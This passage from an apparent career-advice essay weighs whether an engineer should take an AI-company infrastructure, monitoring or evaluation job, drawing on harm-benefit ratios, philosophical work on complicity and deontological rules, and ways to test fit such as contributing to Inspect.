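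80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against careers that directly cause significant harm, even when the benefits seem larger. One reason is that people overestimate the benefits of plans they like and overlook indirect harms. It also gives weight to moral views on which some acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm, since nobody can be sure those views are mistaken.

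A rough impression from the philosophical literature is that benefits 100 times the harm can justify an otherwise forbidden act. People who judge mainly by consequences might accept a ratio of 10, and stricter people might require more than 1,000. Below the threshold, it matters whether the harm is a means to the good result, whether the victims consent and whether anyone is exploited. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times the harm might be enough.

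The infrastructure job's benefits are about 1.5 times its harm, so it fails even the mildest of these tests. The monitoring job's ratio is about eight, which would be enough to justify harm that is a side effect. But the public hasn't consented to the risks of faster AI progress, and 80,000 Hours says a lack of consent usually counts against taking the job.

MacAskill argues that because carbon emissions harm everybody slightly, an engineer at an oil company who reduces total emissions makes nobody worse off, and well-informed victims would want them to take the job. Faster AI progress and better monitoring also affect largely the same people, so if the monitoring job lowers their overall risk, they would have reason to welcome it. This defence applies to the infrastructure job only if the donations actually happen and are effective, which is much less certain than the speed-up in AI progress.

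In 80,000 Hours' example of an acceptable trade, the margin was much larger. The organization estimated that a financier who gave $50,000 a year to buy malaria nets did over 50 times as much good as harm, but still didn't think this obviously settled the matter. The margin was large because the money went to people far poorer than those the work harmed. An engineer who donates to AI safety doesn't have that advantage. At a direction of −0.5, they would have to give about $240,000 a year just to cancel the harm of their work.

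Another objection applies whatever the ratios are. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) quotes and criticises its best-known form, the philosopher Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle. Under this principle, people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". One of Kutz's examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some go into land mines. Another is a pacifist whose military-funded research will probably end up in weapons, and who says she only works in the lab. Kutz rejects this excuse because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

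Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on what people can believe about themselves, since some are very good at self-deception. She asks instead whether someone can coherently describe their role as harmless, given the organisation's aims and rules. An engineer who says "I only run the servers" does badly on this test if the company exists to build ever more powerful models and revenue from the servers funds those models. An engineer who says "I build the system that can stop them" does better, provided somebody has the authority to use it.

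Being replaceable also doesn't fully excuse an engineer from complicity in harm. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, imagines ten thousand strangers who each hit a man with a rock when ten rocks would have killed him. Every thrower contributed to his death, even though no single throw made a difference. By the same reasoning, an engineer who takes a harmful job contributes to the harm even if the company would have filled the job the next day. The 0.44 in the table leaves out this contribution because it measures only the difference the engineer makes.

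But Katz also concludes that a very small contribution usually won't make an act wrong overall. Lepora (2017) treats complicity as a matter of degree, depending on factors such as how close, frequent and reversible the contribution is. An infrastructure engineer contributes directly and every day, whereas someone who builds monitors contributes mainly by making the company's products easier to trust, and could switch to work that doesn't have that effect.

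People in the AI safety movement disagree about whether any absolute rule applies. *What Deontological Bars?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses such rules in relation to people who want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race. One reason for firm rules is that far more people believe they can foresee the good results of a forbidden act than actually can. A reply, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that a rule against working for a harmful company should apply only to people who believe the company is likely to cause harm.

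On that account, the infrastructure job could be forbidden to an engineer who puts its direction at −0.5 but allowed for a colleague who puts it at 0.9. This allows for honest disagreement, but it also rewards people for believing what suits them. The colleague may own shares, for example, and so have a financial reason to favor the higher estimate. Carlsmith likewise separates whether a job is permissible from whether it does good. His intuition is that some people he knows at AI companies pass both tests, but he doesn't claim to have settled the question.

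Anyone who accepts a firm rule should apply it before calculating the totals. If the rule excludes the infrastructure job, a high total doesn't make that job acceptable.

### An hour on the phone and a weekend of code

The engineer's choice between the top two offers depends most on whether anyone acts on the institute's work. Suppose the chance that someone does is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. At 70%, the evaluation platform job is worth 0.61 and is the better offer, but at 30% it is worth 0.31 and monitoring is better. Knowing which chance is correct would raise the expected value of the choice from 0.46 to 0.50, a gain equivalent to about nine working days of pure safety work per year in the job.

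A former member of the institute's team can't offer certainty, but if their account would point the right way 80% of the time, it is worth about a day and a half of work for every year in the job, which easily justifies an hour's conversation. The engineer can ask what changed after the last few serious results, without asking for anything confidential. The engineer should ideally speak to two people who left for different reasons, since one may be bitter and the other may still depend on the institute for references. The engineer can ask the same questions of someone who has left the company's monitoring team.

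A small project is a better test of fit. The AI Security Institute's Inspect is open source, so the engineer can fix a bug in it over a weekend and see how the maintainers respond. This could show that the engineer dislikes the work or needs months to learn it, though it won't reveal a difference in productivity as small as 17%.

Both sides learn more from a longer trial. Carlsmith did a three-month trial at Open Philanthropy before he joined full-time. An engineer with a job and a mortgage may not be able to do that, but could offer to do two weeks of paid contract work for the institute during a holiday, if their employer allows it. By the end, they should know which results the team sent out and whether anyone replied.
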